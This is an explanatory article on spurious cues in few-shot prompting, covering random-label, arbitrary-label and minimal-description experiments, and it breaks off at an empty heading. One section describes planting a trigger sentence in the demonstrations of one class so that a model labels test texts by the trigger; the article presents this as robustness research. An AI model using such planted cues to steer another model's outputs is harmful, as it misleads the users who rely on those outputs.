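# Spurious label cues in in-context learning, and whether random labels and minimal task descriptions remove them

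## What a few-shot prompt contains and which shortcuts it allows

In-context learning (ICL) means performing a task from examples in the prompt, with no change to the model's weights. For example, to sort customer reviews into favourable and unfavourable ones, a user writes out a few reviews with the right answers, adds a new review, and lets a language model continue the text. The term became common with *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which presented the 175-billion-parameter model GPT-3. The paper contrasted ICL with fine-tuning, which continues training a model on thousands of labelled examples of one task. GPT-3 received an instruction alone (zero-shot), an instruction with one example (one-shot), or as many examples as its context window would hold, typically 10 to 100 (few-shot). Its accuracy on the trivia benchmark TriviaQA was 64.3% zero-shot,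 68.0% one-shot and 71.2% few-shot.

Examples help, but Brown and colleagues left open whether the model learns a new task from them or recognises one from its training. This matters in practice because a model can be right for a reason that fails later. It may ignore the examples and guess the task from familiar answer words, or it may follow an irrelevant detail that happened to accompany one answer. Researchers have tried to prevent both shortcuts by changing the labels, a method often called "random labels", and by shortening or omitting the instruction.

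### The parts of a prompt

Here is a small prompt for sentiment analysis, the task of telling whether a text expresses approval or disapproval.

| Part | Text | Label word |
|---|---|---|
| Task description | Decide whether the review is positive or negative. | |
| Demonstration 1 | The dumplings were worth the wait. | positive |
| Demonstration 2 | Nobody picked up the phone for three days. | negative |
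| Demonstration 3 | Best noodle soup in town. | positive |
| Demonstration 4 | The lift was broken and the lobby smelled of paint. | negative |
| Query | The curry was cold and tasted of nothing. | ? |

The task description is the instruction in plain language. A minimal one specifies only the output format, and some experiments have none. Each demonstration pairs an input with its label. A label word is the text that stands for a class, here "positive" or "negative", though any other text could be used. The query is the new input that the model has to label.

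Dong, Li and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on In-context Learning*, give a formal definition. Write I for the optional description, D = (x₁, y₁, …, x_k, y_k) for the k demonstrations, and x for the query. The model scores every candidate label y by

p(y | I, D, x)

and its prediction is the candidate with the highest score. The weights stay as they were, so whatever the model picks up from D is gone with the next prompt.

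The label words appear in the description, the demonstrations and the list of candidates. Wei, Hou and colleagues (2023) concluded in *Symbol Tuning Improves In-Context Learning in Language Models* that the instruction and natural label words define the task redundantly, so a model can do without the demonstrations. In the table, for example, the curry review is still easy to classify when the four demonstrations are covered.

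### Two shortcuts

Song, Li and colleagues define a shortcut in *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024) as a decision rule that performs well on standard benchmarks but fails under harder test conditions. They call shortcuts "instinctive" if they come from the model's training and are present whatever the demonstrations contain, and "acquired" if they come from the demonstrations. The review prompt allows one shortcut of each kind.

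The word "positive" often appears near sentiment classification in the text on which developers train models. From that word alone a model can infer the task, and it can then judge the query by what it already associates with praise and complaint. This is the label-word shortcut, and a task description can feed it just as well. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, call the underlying ability task recognition, as opposed to task learning, and they put it as an equation:

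p(y | x, {xᵢ, yᵢ}) = p(y | x, {xᵢ}, {yᵢ})

The prediction depends on which inputs and labels the prompt contains, but not on how they are paired. A model working purely in this way would give the same answer if someone shuffled the four labels among the inputs.

The label-word shortcut does no harm in ordinary sentiment analysis, but it fails when the user means something else by the words. For example, a hospital might use "positive" to label patients' letters that report a positive test result. A model that interprets the word as it would in a review would sort the letters by sentiment instead of by test result.

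The other shortcut, the input-cue shortcut, uses the content of the inputs. Both positive reviews in the table mention food and neither negative one does, so a model could answer "positive" whenever a review mentions food, and it would then label the cold curry review positive. *Explore Spurious Correlations at the Concept Level in Language Models* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) gives almost the same example, in which praise for burgers and salsa is labeled positive, remarks about an airport and a closed business are labeled negative, and the query is a complaint about an overdressed Thai steak. None of the demonstrations contain the words "Thai steak". The cue is the concept of food, so deleting one particular word would not remove it.

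Such cues also occur naturally. Zhou and colleagues counted the labels that accompany different concepts in standard datasets and found strong imbalances. Food appears mostly with positive labels in Yelp reviews, as does music in IMDB film reviews. Demonstrations drawn from such a dataset can easily show the same pattern as those in the table. Zhou and colleagues therefore built two kinds of prompt for their experiments. In the biased kind, half the demonstrations contain the concept and share one label, while the other half lack it and have a different label. In the balanced kind, half the demonstrations contain the concept and the labels are evenly split.

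*Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners* (Tang, Kong and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to infer the label from such a prompt, one from the meaning of the text and one from the cue. Both fit the demonstrations perfectly. To tell which one a model uses, Tang and colleagues use an anti-shortcut test set, in which the cue appears in texts of the wrong class, so a model that relies on the cue fails. The curry review is an example of such a text.

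The two shortcuts also give different answers on the curry item. A model that ignores the demonstrations and takes "negative" in its usual sense labels it correctly, while a model that goes by the food labels it incorrectly. Relying on familiar label words may be a problem in general, but here it protects against the misleading food cue.

### Spurious correlations and distribution shift

In a spurious correlation such as the food cue, a feature occurs with a label in the given examples but does not help make that label correct. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) gives a cruder example, a training set in which 90% of the correct answers and none of the incorrect ones contain a random date such as 1947, although no question requires a date.

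A cue like this does no harm as long as the test data resemble the examples. If most food reviews in the test data are positive too, relying on the mention of food even raises accuracy, so accuracy on such data cannot expose the shortcut. The harm comes with distribution shift, a difference between the data in a model's training or prompt and the data it has to work on. One experiment in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) tests an extreme case. In the data for fine-tuning a Llama 3 model, reviews that mention ambiance always have a sentiment score of 3 or 4 on a scale from 0 to 4. The test data reverse this correlation, so a model that relies on ambiance loses accuracy. If S is the cue and y is the label, p(y | S) changes between training and test, while the relation between the opinion in a review and its label stays the same.

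Researchers disagree about which correlations are spurious. *Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) takes the broadest view, that in language understanding every correlation between a single feature and a label is spurious. Formally, p(y | xᵢ) should be uniform for each feature xᵢ, which means 0.5 for each label when there are two classes. For example, the word "amazing" occurs more often in favourable film reviews, but a competent reader knows that a film can be "anything but amazing" and does not decide by the word alone.

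They also show why real datasets violate the condition. Suppose a person collects examples from a perfectly balanced source, but whenever the feature turns up with label 0, discards the example with probability r. Among examples with the feature, half have label 1 and all of these survive. The other half have label 0, and a fraction 1 − r of them survives. The feature then goes with label 1 with probability

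1 / (1 + (1 − r)) = 1 / (2 − r)

which is two thirds for r = 0.5. Collecting more data in the same way does not bring the figure back to one half; it only makes the deviation easier to detect. On SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither, Gardner and colleagues found deviations for a very large number of words, including such plain ones as "for" and "to". These matter to models. ALBERT, a small language model fine-tuned on SNLI, gave the associated class a probability 7.9 to 14.7 percentage points higher for strongly associated words than for weakly associated ones.

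Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects that this groups together different kinds of features. In "the pizza was amazing", both "pizza" and "amazing" may correlate with praise. Replacing "pizza" with "film" leaves the sentiment unchanged, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it. Eisenstein would call only features like "pizza" spurious, since they are informative about the label even though changing them does not change it. These features are also the most likely to fail in a new domain. The correlation between "pizza" and praise could reverse in a population of diners who dislike pizza, while "amazing" would stop indicating praise only if the word changed its meaning.

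Eisenstein's toy grammar also shows how rarely the uniform condition can hold. Its sentences consist of a target, a verb phrase that may contain a negation, and an adjective. For each part to be uninformative on its own, the targets must be equally popular and negated sentences must make up exactly half of each class. Even then, the adjective and the negation together determine the sentiment, so a feature that has zero correlation with the label can still be relevant. Eisenstein concludes that no statistic of the data can identify the harmful correlations without knowledge of the domain.

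Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, question balancing as a remedy for spurious correlations. In their example, the training set labels "very good" and "not bad" as positive, and "very bad" and "not good" as negative, so each word appears equally often in both classes. A model can still memorise the word pairs, and it will then classify "not very good" as positive because it contains "very good". Balancing the pairs as well would prevent this, but it would leave nothing to learn in a dataset this small. The same happens with longer texts once every combination of words is balanced. They add that some of these correlations are useful. For example, people are usually happy to receive a gift, and a reader without further context should assume so.

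Eisenstein's criterion seems more useful for prompts. Gardner and colleagues' condition treats "cold" and "curry" alike, but a user who wants to classify sentiment cares about only one of them. The food cue is spurious by either criterion, so an experiment that plants an irrelevant cue does not depend on which one is right. A remedy does depend on it, because someone who wanted to sort reviews by whether they mention food could write the same four demonstrations as in the table, split the same way. Nothing in D shows which feature matters, so that information has to come from elsewhere, most obviously from the task description and the label words.

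### What "random labels" can mean

Several designs with this name or a similar one change those carriers or the pairing between inputs and labels. They differ in whether the prompt still contains a mapping that a model could learn.

*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu et al., 2022) draws each demonstration's label uniformly from the usual label set, regardless of the input. "Random wrong labels" is a convenient but slightly inaccurate name for this, because with two classes about half of the labels are correct by chance. Inputs and labels are unrelated, so no person or model could learn the mapping from such a prompt, but the prompt still contains the familiar label words. Another variant in the paper pairs the inputs at random with random English words, which removes both the mapping and the familiar label words.

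Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, produce random labels another way, by flipping a growing share of the labels in two-class tasks. With 50% flipped, the labels are random. With 100% flipped, every "positive" has become "negative" and vice versa, so a model can again learn the mapping, now reversed.

With arbitrary labels, the experimenter instead replaces each class name with a meaningless symbol and keeps it the same throughout the prompt, so praise is always "foo" and complaint always "bar". The model can still learn the mapping from the examples, and has to if the prompt doesn't describe the task. *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* uses foo and bar by default. Pan and colleagues use numbers, letters or signs, with a template that contains no information about the task. They draw a new one-to-one assignment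 for every prompt because, they say, pretraining leaves even "0" slightly associated with "negative".

Some experimenters change the label words and keep the task description. In *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting* (2025), the prompt for a news dataset still asks for the article's topic, but words such as "river", "stone" and "cloud" replace the topic names. The prompt format refers to "incorrect" labels, but each word always replaces the same topic, so the labels are arbitrary and a model can learn them. The description specifies that the task is to classify topics, but only the demonstrations can show which topic "river" stands for.

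Agrawal and Ganapathy (2025), in *Spoken Language Understanding on Unseen Tasks With In-Context Learning*, fine-tune a speech model on prompts that define every class in writing, and they permute the definitions between training batches. In one batch "neutral" means any hint of approval or happiness, and in another it means any hint of criticism or sadness. They call this random label fine-tuning. Within a batch, though, the demonstrations and the query share the same definitions, so the model can learn the mapping each time from both the definitions and the demonstrations. For sentiment with three classes, they used all six possible orders.

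### What each design can remove

A short calculation shows which shortcut each of these designs can affect. Let S record whether a review mentions food and let Y be its class. The mutual information

I(S; Y) = Σ p(s, y) log₂ [ p(s, y) / (p(s) p(y)) ]

measures in bits how much S reveals about Y. In the four demonstrations above it is 1 bit, the maximum for two equally frequent classes. Now rename the classes by a one-to-one map π, with "positive" becoming "foo" and "negative" becoming "bar". Every pair (s, y) turns into (s, π(y)) and keeps its frequency. The sum has the same terms under new names, and therefore

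I(S; Y) = I(S; π(Y)).

Food was perfectly correlated with "positive" before the renaming and is perfectly correlated with "foo" after it. The same is true of the opinion in the review, which should decide the label, so renaming gives neither feature an advantage. The model's prior knowledge of the label words no longer applies. Arbitrary labels should therefore remove the label-word shortcut, provided the task description is also removed, but leave the input-cue shortcut in place. The equation also covers flipping and reshuffling, since both are one-to-one maps.

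Drawing a new π for each prompt keeps the weights from storing a rule such as "food means foo" during training, because food no longer predicts any particular symbol across prompts. But π is constant within a single prompt, so a model can still use the link between food and "foo" in that prompt as easily as before.

Random wrong labels have roughly the opposite effect. Each label is independent of its input, so on average neither the food nor the opinion predicts it. In a small sample, however, the cue can reappear by chance. If four demonstrations mention food and there are two labels, the probability that all four receive the same label is 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 1/8. With only two food reviews, as in the table, it is 1/2. A prompt also has many features besides food. If ten features each occur in four demonstrations, and we treat them as independent for simplicity, the chance that at least one always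 appears with the same label is 1 − (7/8)¹⁰, or about 74%. The words "positive" and "negative" also remain in the prompt, and with no mapping to learn, the model can do better than guessing only by using the label-word shortcut.

| Design | Is there a mapping to learn? | Label-word shortcut | Input-cue shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random wrong labels | No | Stays | Goes on average; can return by chance |
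| Random English words, random pairing | No | Goes, if the description goes too | Goes on average; can return by chance |
| Arbitrary labels | Yes | Goes, if the description goes too | Stays |
| Flipped labels | Yes, in reverse | Stays, and gives wrong answers | Stays |
| Reshuffled labels, in training | Yes, a new one in each batch | Becomes unreliable | Stays |

A minimal description changes no entry in the last column, since p(s, y) does not depend on the instruction.

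Experiments could overturn these predictions. Mutual information measures what information a prompt makes available, which may differ from what a model uses. Renaming the labels might lead a model to attend more closely to the texts and find the opinion in them. It might equally reduce accuracy by removing the prior knowledge that would have led the model to label the curry example correctly. The direct test is to keep the demonstrations and their cue constant, change only the label words, and compare accuracy on an anti-shortcut test set. If "foo" and "bar" gave markedly higher accuracy than "positive" and "negative", arbitrary labels would be weakening the input-cue shortcut in a way the calculation omits.

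## Replacing the labels in the examples with random ones

One way to detect the label-word shortcut is to give a model random wrong labels and see whether it still answers well. Min and colleagues ran this test on many models and datasets in 2022 and found that random labels did surprisingly little harm. Much of the later work disputes how general that finding is.

### Correct labels against random ones

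Min and colleagues used six language models, ranging from GPT-2 Large and MetaICL, which is derived from it (774 million parameters each), to GPT-3. They scored each model with two methods and counted each combination as a separate model, for a total of 12. The direct method picks the label most probable after the query, p(y | x). The channel method puts the label before the text in each pair and picks the label that makes the query's text most probable, p(x | y).

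The 26 datasets comprised 16 classification tasks, such as detecting hate speech, and 10 multiple-choice tasks. Each prompt contained 16 demonstrations in a minimal template, which gives the text and then its label, with no instruction. To save computation, the two largest models ran on only six of the datasets, so there is less evidence for them than for the smaller models.

Demonstrations with correct labels raised most of the models' scores considerably. Replacing those labels with random ones lowered scores by 0 to 5 percentage points, with an average drop of 2.6 in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. The classification scores are macro-F1, which weights rare and common classes equally. MetaICL, which was trained on many tasks in the few-shot format, lost only 0.1 to 0.9 points. Min and colleagues suspect that such training makes a model more likely to ignore which label goes with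 which input, because the format and the label words are easier to exploit.

Some random labels are correct by chance, and these might be enough to convey the task, so Min and colleagues also used nine of the datasets to test prompts in which every label was wrong. MetaICL kept 92% of the gain from demonstrations in classification and all of it in multiple choice. GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, kept 97% of the gain in multiple choice. It lost nearly 10 points in classification but still did better than without demonstrations. Scores also hardly rose beyond eight demonstrations, even when the labels were correct, whereas a system that was learning the mapping from examples would normally keep improving.

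Random labels did little harm, both with hand-written templates that spell out the question and with minimal templates that have no task description. Omitting the description is evidently not enough to make a model depend on the demonstrations when the labels are words like "positive" and "negative".

### What the demonstrations contribute instead

To find out why demonstrations help, Min and colleagues removed the demonstrations' other properties one at a time. They first replaced the inputs with unrelated sentences from a news corpus and kept the usual label words. Performance dropped by 3 to 16 points for GPT-J under both scoring methods and for MetaICL under the channel method. It barely dropped for MetaICL under the direct method.

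Next they kept the inputs and used random English words as labels. With direct scoring, scores were 5 to 16 points lower than with random labels from the usual set. This gap roughly measures what familiar label words contribute, and it exceeds the 0 to 5 points that correct pairing contributed. With channel scoring, the drop was only 0 to 2 points. Their explanation is that a direct model has to produce the right label word, so it benefits from having seen it, while a channel model only conditions on the word. The candidate labels for the query were presumably still the usual ones, since nothing else in such a prompt could raise the score above chance. If so, the channel prompts still contained the familiar words, but after the examples.

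Finally, they removed the format by listing the inputs without labels or the labels without inputs. Scores dropped to about the level reached with no demonstrations, or lower. When the demonstrations kept the format but paired random news sentences with random labels, MetaICL with direct scoring retained 95% of its gain in classification.

Min and colleagues conclude that the models do not learn new tasks from the prompt, if learning means capturing the relation between inputs and labels. They warn that in-context learning may therefore fail on a task whose mapping the model has not already picked up in pretraining. The models do learn in a looser sense, since they adapt to the kind of text, the set of labels and the format.

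### How much the average hides

Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, object that an average over datasets conceals large differences between them. They repeated the experiment on 17 classification datasets, mainly with GPT-J and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, and introduced two measures. The first, sensitivity, is the slope β₁ of a straight line fitted to accuracy y against the percentage s of correct labels in the prompt:

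y = β₀ + β₁s

In their setup the average slope was as high as 0.309, so accuracy fell by about 0.3 points for each additional percentage point of wrong labels. For individual datasets the slope ranged from slightly below zero to 0.815.

The second measure compares the damage done by random labels with the benefit of having demonstrations at all:

GLER = (y_correct − y_random) / (y_correct − y_none)

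The ground-truth label effect ratio (GLER) is limited to values between 0 and 1. The table gives some of the accuracies behind these measures, in per cent. "Shuffled" means that the demonstrations' labels are exchanged among the inputs, so the label frequencies stay the same.

| Dataset | Model | No demonstrations | Correct | Random | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | GPT-J | 75.5 | 90.3 | 53.6 | 64.0 |
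| SST-2 (film reviews) | GPT-NeoX | 74.5 | 88.3 | 84.9 | 84.3 |
| Financial PhraseBank (financial news) | GPT-J | 29.6 | 71.0 | 20.2 | 44.8 |
| Financial PhraseBank (financial news) | GPT-NeoX | 21.9 | 80.2 | 33.6 | 57.6 |
| RTE (does one text imply another?) | GPT-J | 52.7 | 53.7 | 51.1 | 53.6 |
| Hate speech forum posts | GPT-J | 89.5 | 80.5 | 64.0 | 87.7 |

With random labels on the film reviews, GPT-NeoX loses 3.3 of the 13.7 points that demonstrations had added, a ratio of 0.24. GPT-J loses 36.7 points, more than the 14.8 that demonstrations had added, so its ratio is the maximum of 1 and it does worse than with no demonstrations. Two models of the same generation thus support opposite conclusions on the same dataset. In the RTE row, GPT-J's score barely changes because it is near chance even with correct labels. Yoo and colleagues found that wherever sensitivity was below 0.1, the model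 could hardly do the task. Including such datasets in an average understates the drop on tasks that the model can do.

The hate speech row needs more caution, although this dataset has the steepest slope. A model can get 89.5% accuracy by giving every post the most frequent label, and shuffled labels do better on this dataset than correct ones. Drawing random labels evenly from all classes changes the label frequencies in the prompt, which seems to cause much of the loss in accuracy. GPT-J's accuracy falls by 16.5 points on this dataset, but its macro-F1 falls by only 3.9. Yoo and colleagues acknowledge the problem. When they balanced the prompt labels for datasets with unequal classes, average sensitivity dropped but was still 0.189 for GPT-NeoX and 0.308 for GPT-J. The film reviews are better evidence because their two classes are about equally common.

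Sensitivity also depends on how the model is prompted. Channel scoring lowered it, which explains part of the disagreement, since Min and colleagues used channel scoring for many of their classification results. More demonstrations raised sensitivity, while more detailed task descriptions reduced both sensitivity and the ratio without reducing accuracy. A short description therefore helps somewhat, because the model makes more use of the labels in the demonstrations, even if it does not remove the label-word shortcut.

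### Changes that accuracy does not register

Accuracy records only whether the correct label gets the highest probability. If that probability falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the answer is still correct, but the model is much less sure of it, and the natural logarithm of the probability falls by 0.4. In *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023) therefore compared average log-likelihoods, the average logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct label. They tested models from the Llama, Llama 2 and Falcon families on nine tasks, with every number of demonstrations from zero to the most that fit into the prompt. They drew the random labels from each task's training set, which roughly preserves the class frequencies and so avoids the problem with the hate speech data.

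Where correct labels let a model do better than guessing, replacing them with random ones almost always worsened its log-likelihood. The largest model, Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, did worse on all nine tasks. Its log-likelihood fell by 0.51 on the film reviews and 0.80 on AG News, where the task is to name an article's topic, but by only 0.04 on one paraphrase task. Accuracy often reflected little of this decline. On the film reviews, only the 40-billion-parameter Falcon model lost much accuracy, although log-likelihood worsened for all the Falcon models.

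Kossen and colleagues suggest four reasons why Min and colleagues saw so little effect. The earlier study did not look at probabilities, it used only 16 demonstrations in the main experiment, only one of its models had more than 20 billion parameters, and on some tasks the models may have been close to guessing anyway. The first reason is compatible with the 2022 result, because a model can keep most of its accuracy under random labels while its probabilities still reflect that the labels are unreliable. But the effect on probabilities does rule out the stronger reading, that which label is paired with which input makes no difference to what the model computes.

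### Task recognition and task learning

Pan and colleagues use three settings to try to measure task recognition and task learning separately, since an ordinary prompt mixes them. GOLD has correct labels and a natural-language template, such as "The sentiment is positive", so both can help. RANDOM keeps that template but draws the labels at random, which leaves only recognition. ABSTRACT uses arbitrary labels and gives no task information, which leaves only learning. They ran all three on 16 classification datasets, with 8, 16 and 32 demonstrations and models from 350 million to 175 billion parameters.

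Accuracy under RANDOM hardly changed with model size or the number of demonstrations. Even the smallest GPT-3 model, with 350 million parameters, was about 10 points above guessing with eight demonstrations. Under ABSTRACT, small models did poorly however many demonstrations they had, while large ones improved steadily with more. With 32 demonstrations, the largest models were well above their own RANDOM accuracy, and with 16, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models matched GOLD. Llama models also improved but did not reach GOLD accuracy. ABSTRACT accuracy rose more steeply for sentiment analysis than for natural language inference, a harder task on which the models seem to depend more on what they already know.

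This explains much of the disagreement. The gap between correct and random labels was small mostly in smaller models given few demonstrations. As models grow, GOLD improves and RANDOM does not, so the gap widens. These results all date from 2022 and 2023 and cover models from GPT-2 to Llama 2, few of which were instruction-tuned. Given the trend with size, a drop of two or three points for GPT-J would be a poor predictor of the drop for a 2026 model.

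RANDOM and ABSTRACT differ in both labels and template, so comparing them cannot separate the effect of the label words from that of the description. RANDOM may also underestimate recognition in capable models. A model that is good at learning from demonstrations can learn from random ones that the labels are unpredictable, which lowers its accuracy even though it has recognised the task. Pan and colleagues themselves question ABSTRACT, because a model might match the pattern in the demonstrations to a concept from pretraining, which would be an advanced form of recognition.

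Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, follow the two abilities through pretraining. They took 16 intermediate checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) as well as the final one from each of several models with up to 12 billion parameters. Between consecutive checkpoints they computed the change in accuracy under random labels, ΔR, and under abstract labels, ΔA. They count an interval as competition if

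ΔR × ΔA < 0, with |ΔR| and |ΔA| both above 0.01,

which means that one ability improved by more than a percentage point while the other deteriorated by more than one. Competition occurred in 37.5% of intervals for the models Pythia-6.9B and OLMo-7B and in 56.25% for MiniCPM-2B. They measure its intensity by the size of the loss relative to the gain. Models with more intense competition tended to have lower final accuracy in ordinary in-context learning, with a correlation of −0.591. Within the Pythia family, larger models showed competition earlier in training but less intensely.

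This is weaker evidence than the word "competition" suggests. Two quantities that fluctuate independently also move in opposite directions about half the time. The share for Pythia-6.9B rises from 12.5% to 53% with 32 checkpoints instead of 8, so it depends heavily on how finely training is divided. And with at most eleven models, six of them from one family, a correlation of −0.591 is not significant at the usual 5% level.

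A second experiment by Wang and colleagues suggests more directly that the two abilities are partly separate. They combined the predictions of two checkpoints of Pythia-1B, one given a prompt with random labels and the other a prompt with abstract labels. They chose the best checkpoint for each setting and weighted its predictions by how far its accuracy exceeded chance. The pair averaged 56.25% accuracy over 16 datasets, compared with 44.55% for Pythia-1B alone with ordinary prompts and 51.74% for Pythia-12B. Combining randomly chosen checkpoints still gave 52.66%, so most of the gain came from combining the predictions rather than from choosing the best checkpoints.

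### Tasks that pretraining cannot supply

Replacing the labels in sentiment analysis with numbers does not make it a new task. For a stricter test of task learning, Kossen and colleagues built a task that no model could have seen before. They took 109 private messages between two of the paper's authors, 58 by one and 51 by the other, and asked models to identify the writer. A model might know about authorship identification in general, but it could not know how these two people write. Llama 2 models of all sizes did better than guessing and improved with more demonstrations. Of all the models tested, only the instruction-tuned 7-billion-parameter Falcon failed.

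The result is hard to check because the dataset is small and has to stay private, but it is also hard to explain without task learning. The models may not have learned anything deep about style, though. A habit such as opening with "Sounds good" would separate two writers quite well, and a model that picks up such habits from a few dozen messages could also pick up an irrelevant one.

Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, examine how a wrong demonstration affects a model that has to rely on the prompt. They chose two tasks on which models perform at chance without demonstrations. In operator induction, the model has to work out which arithmetic operation an unknown sign stands for. For example, "3 ? 4 = 7" and "6 ? 2 = 8" show that the sign means addition. In the other task, invented words stand for real concepts, so that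 "blimontar glemorax" means "red hat". They then corrupted exactly one demonstration by applying a different rule, as in "2 ? 5 = 10".

Across two Qwen3 and two Llama 3 models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, this single change lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points on average and by up to 58 in operator induction. Accuracy still fell with eight demonstrations, seven of them correct. Among the operator induction answers that changed from right to wrong, 81% for Qwen3-4B and 71% for Llama-3.2-3B followed the rule of the corrupted demonstration.

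The damage depended on the corrupted demonstration's position in the prompt, even though all the demonstrations were equally informative. Kossen and colleagues had also found that when the mapping changed partway through a prompt, models gave more weight to the examples nearer the query. To find the cause of the damage, Jiao and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activations. The classifiers could detect both the correct and the corrupted rule in the early and middle layers, but a preference for one answer formed only in the late layers. Switching off a few attention heads, the components that pass information between positions in the text, improved performance by over 10%.

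Sixteen random labels lowered scores by a few points in the 2022 experiments, while one wrong example in eight can lower them far more here. The models and tasks differ, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but the most likely reason is that the models here can't use the label words as a shortcut. They can't learn from pretraining what the unknown sign means in a particular prompt. On a familiar task, a model can rely on prior knowledge despite wrong labels, and a user may never notice that some are wrong. The four models tested here are small by 2026 standards, and it isn't known whether the largest current ones would follow the correct examples despite a single wrong one.

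### Random labels as a diagnostic

Accuracy that stays well above chance under random labels is good evidence that the model uses the label-word shortcut, especially if accuracy falls further when random English words replace the familiar label words. Accuracy near chance is weaker evidence that the model does not use the shortcut. GPT-J classified 75.5% of the film reviews correctly without demonstrations, so it could already use the meaning of "positive", but random labels overrode this and brought its accuracy close to chance. A large drop therefore shows that the labels affect the model, but not how much the model relies on the shortcut when the labels are correct.

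For readers running this check on their own prompts, shuffling the existing labels is better than drawing new ones because it keeps the label frequencies the same. Recording probabilities as well as accuracy also helps. The check is uninformative if the model does no better than chance when the labels are correct.

Random labels would be a poor remedy because they would destroy the information that correct labels provide. In the hospital example, correctly labelled letters could teach the model what "positive" means there. We also learn little about the input-cue shortcut from these experiments, because none of them included an irrelevant feature such as the mention of food. A model that ignores random labels may still follow a consistent but misleading pattern in correctly labelled examples.

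## Planting an irrelevant cue in the examples

The experiments with random labels changed only the labels. To test the input-cue shortcut, a researcher instead keeps every label correct and adds something irrelevant to the texts of one class. If the model then gives that class's label to any text with the same addition, it has learned a wrong rule from the examples.

### A sentence that goes with one label

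Tang and colleagues ran this test on six models, two sizes of GPT-2 and four of OPT, a family of open models from Meta. They choose a trigger, such as the sentence "This is a shortcut.", and a target label, such as "positive". They then append the trigger to the demonstrations that have the target label. With four short reviews, the prompt looks like this:

| Part | Text | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration 1 | The dumplings were worth the wait. This is a shortcut. | positive |
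| Demonstration 2 | Nobody picked up the phone for three days. | negative |
| Demonstration 3 | Best noodle soup in town. This is a shortcut. | positive |
| Demonstration 4 | The lift was broken and the lobby smelled of paint. | negative |
| Query | The curry was cold and tasted of nothing. This is a shortcut. | ? |

The query comes from the anti-shortcut test set. The drop in accuracy from ordinary test texts to this set measures how much the model relies on the trigger.

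On the SST-2 film reviews, OPT-13B classified 96.03% of the ordinary texts correctly. Its accuracy on the anti-shortcut set was 20.63 points lower when the trigger was a single word, and 33.72 points lower, at about 62%, when it was the sentence. (The paper gives the word as "water" in one place and "movie" in another. In film reviews, "movie" would be less conspicuous.) With the single-word trigger, GPT2-large's accuracy on a second set of film reviews fell from 63.46% to 22.01%. If the extra word had only confused the model, its accuracy would have drifted towards 50%, so a score of 22% means that the trigger was steering its answers.

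An appended sentence might also lower accuracy just by making the texts odd, so Tang and colleagues tested the trigger in the demonstrations alone and in the test texts alone. With the trigger only in the demonstrations, OPT-13B lost 1.56 points on SST-2 with the trigger word and 3.56 with the trigger sentence. Accuracy for other models and datasets changed by less than 5 points, except for one gain of 6.44. With the trigger only in the test texts, accuracy changed by less than 4 points. The large losses appear only when the trigger is in both places, so the model must be learning the link between trigger and label from the prompt.

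The trigger does the most damage at the end of the text and the least at a random position. Repeating the trigger word increases the damage, and adding demonstrations reduces it. Choosing better demonstrations does not prevent it. The main results already use the ten prompts that did best on validation data, and the same weakness appeared in a separate comparison of good, medium and bad examples.

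The most surprising result comes from prompts with eight demonstrations, where adding the trigger to only one caused a larger loss than adding it to all four that had the target label. A trigger on all four gives 1 bit of information about the label, while a trigger on only one gives about 0.14 bits. A model that weighed cues by how well they predict the label would therefore follow the single trigger much less. The result would make sense if the model copied the label of the demonstration most similar to the query, because a single marked example would stand out more.

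Tang and colleagues also tried four prompt templates. One labels the parts "Review" and "Sentiment", while others use "Input" and "Prediction", which don't reveal the task. The effect was about the same in all four, so a minimal description did not remove the input-cue shortcut. All four templates used ordinary label words, either "positive" and "negative" or "good" and "bad". Labels like "foo" and "bar" were therefore not tested, although renaming the labels leaves the link between cue and class intact.

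### Whether larger models are more susceptible

Tang and colleagues conclude that larger models rely more on shortcuts, but their results only partly support this. A general rule of this kind would be worrying because today's models are far larger than OPT-13B. The table gives the loss in percentage points for the four OPT models. CR is a set of product reviews, and the last two columns show the published losses averaged over four datasets, three of reviews and one of offensive posts.

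| Model | SST-2, sentence | CR, sentence | Average, word | Average, sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 21.83 | 49.76 | 8.8 | 29.6 |
| OPT-2.7B | 27.36 | 58.56 | 5.4 | 30.9 |
| OPT-6.7B | 23.61 | 49.19 | 9.4 | 29.5 |
| OPT-13B | 33.72 | 34.58 | 18.9 | 32.9 |

When the cue is a word, the largest model loses about twice as much as any other, but the loss does not rise steadily with size among the smaller models. When the cue is a sentence, the average loss barely changes with model size. On CR the order reverses, and OPT-13B loses the least.

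The two GPT-2 models differ much more. The word cue lowers average accuracy on the review datasets by 1.04 points for GPT2-base and 33.71 points for GPT2-large. But GPT2-base scored only 50 to 52% on ordinary texts, so it could hardly do the task even without a cue. The sentence cue still cut its accuracy on CR from 52.38% to under 10%.

Results on a second task support the claim even less. The model has to extract the director's name from a text about a film. A marker surrounds the director's name in the demonstrations but an actor's name in the test texts. When the marker was a word, OPT-1.3B lost 15.60 points and OPT-13B lost only 6.60. Tang and colleagues suggest that cues are weaker in this task because their position varies from text to text.

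These results suggest that high accuracy on ordinary texts doesn't protect a model from a planted cue. OPT-13B was the most accurate of the six models at sentiment and still lost a third of its accuracy on SST-2. Six models from two families are too few to show how susceptibility changes with size.

### Writing style and topic

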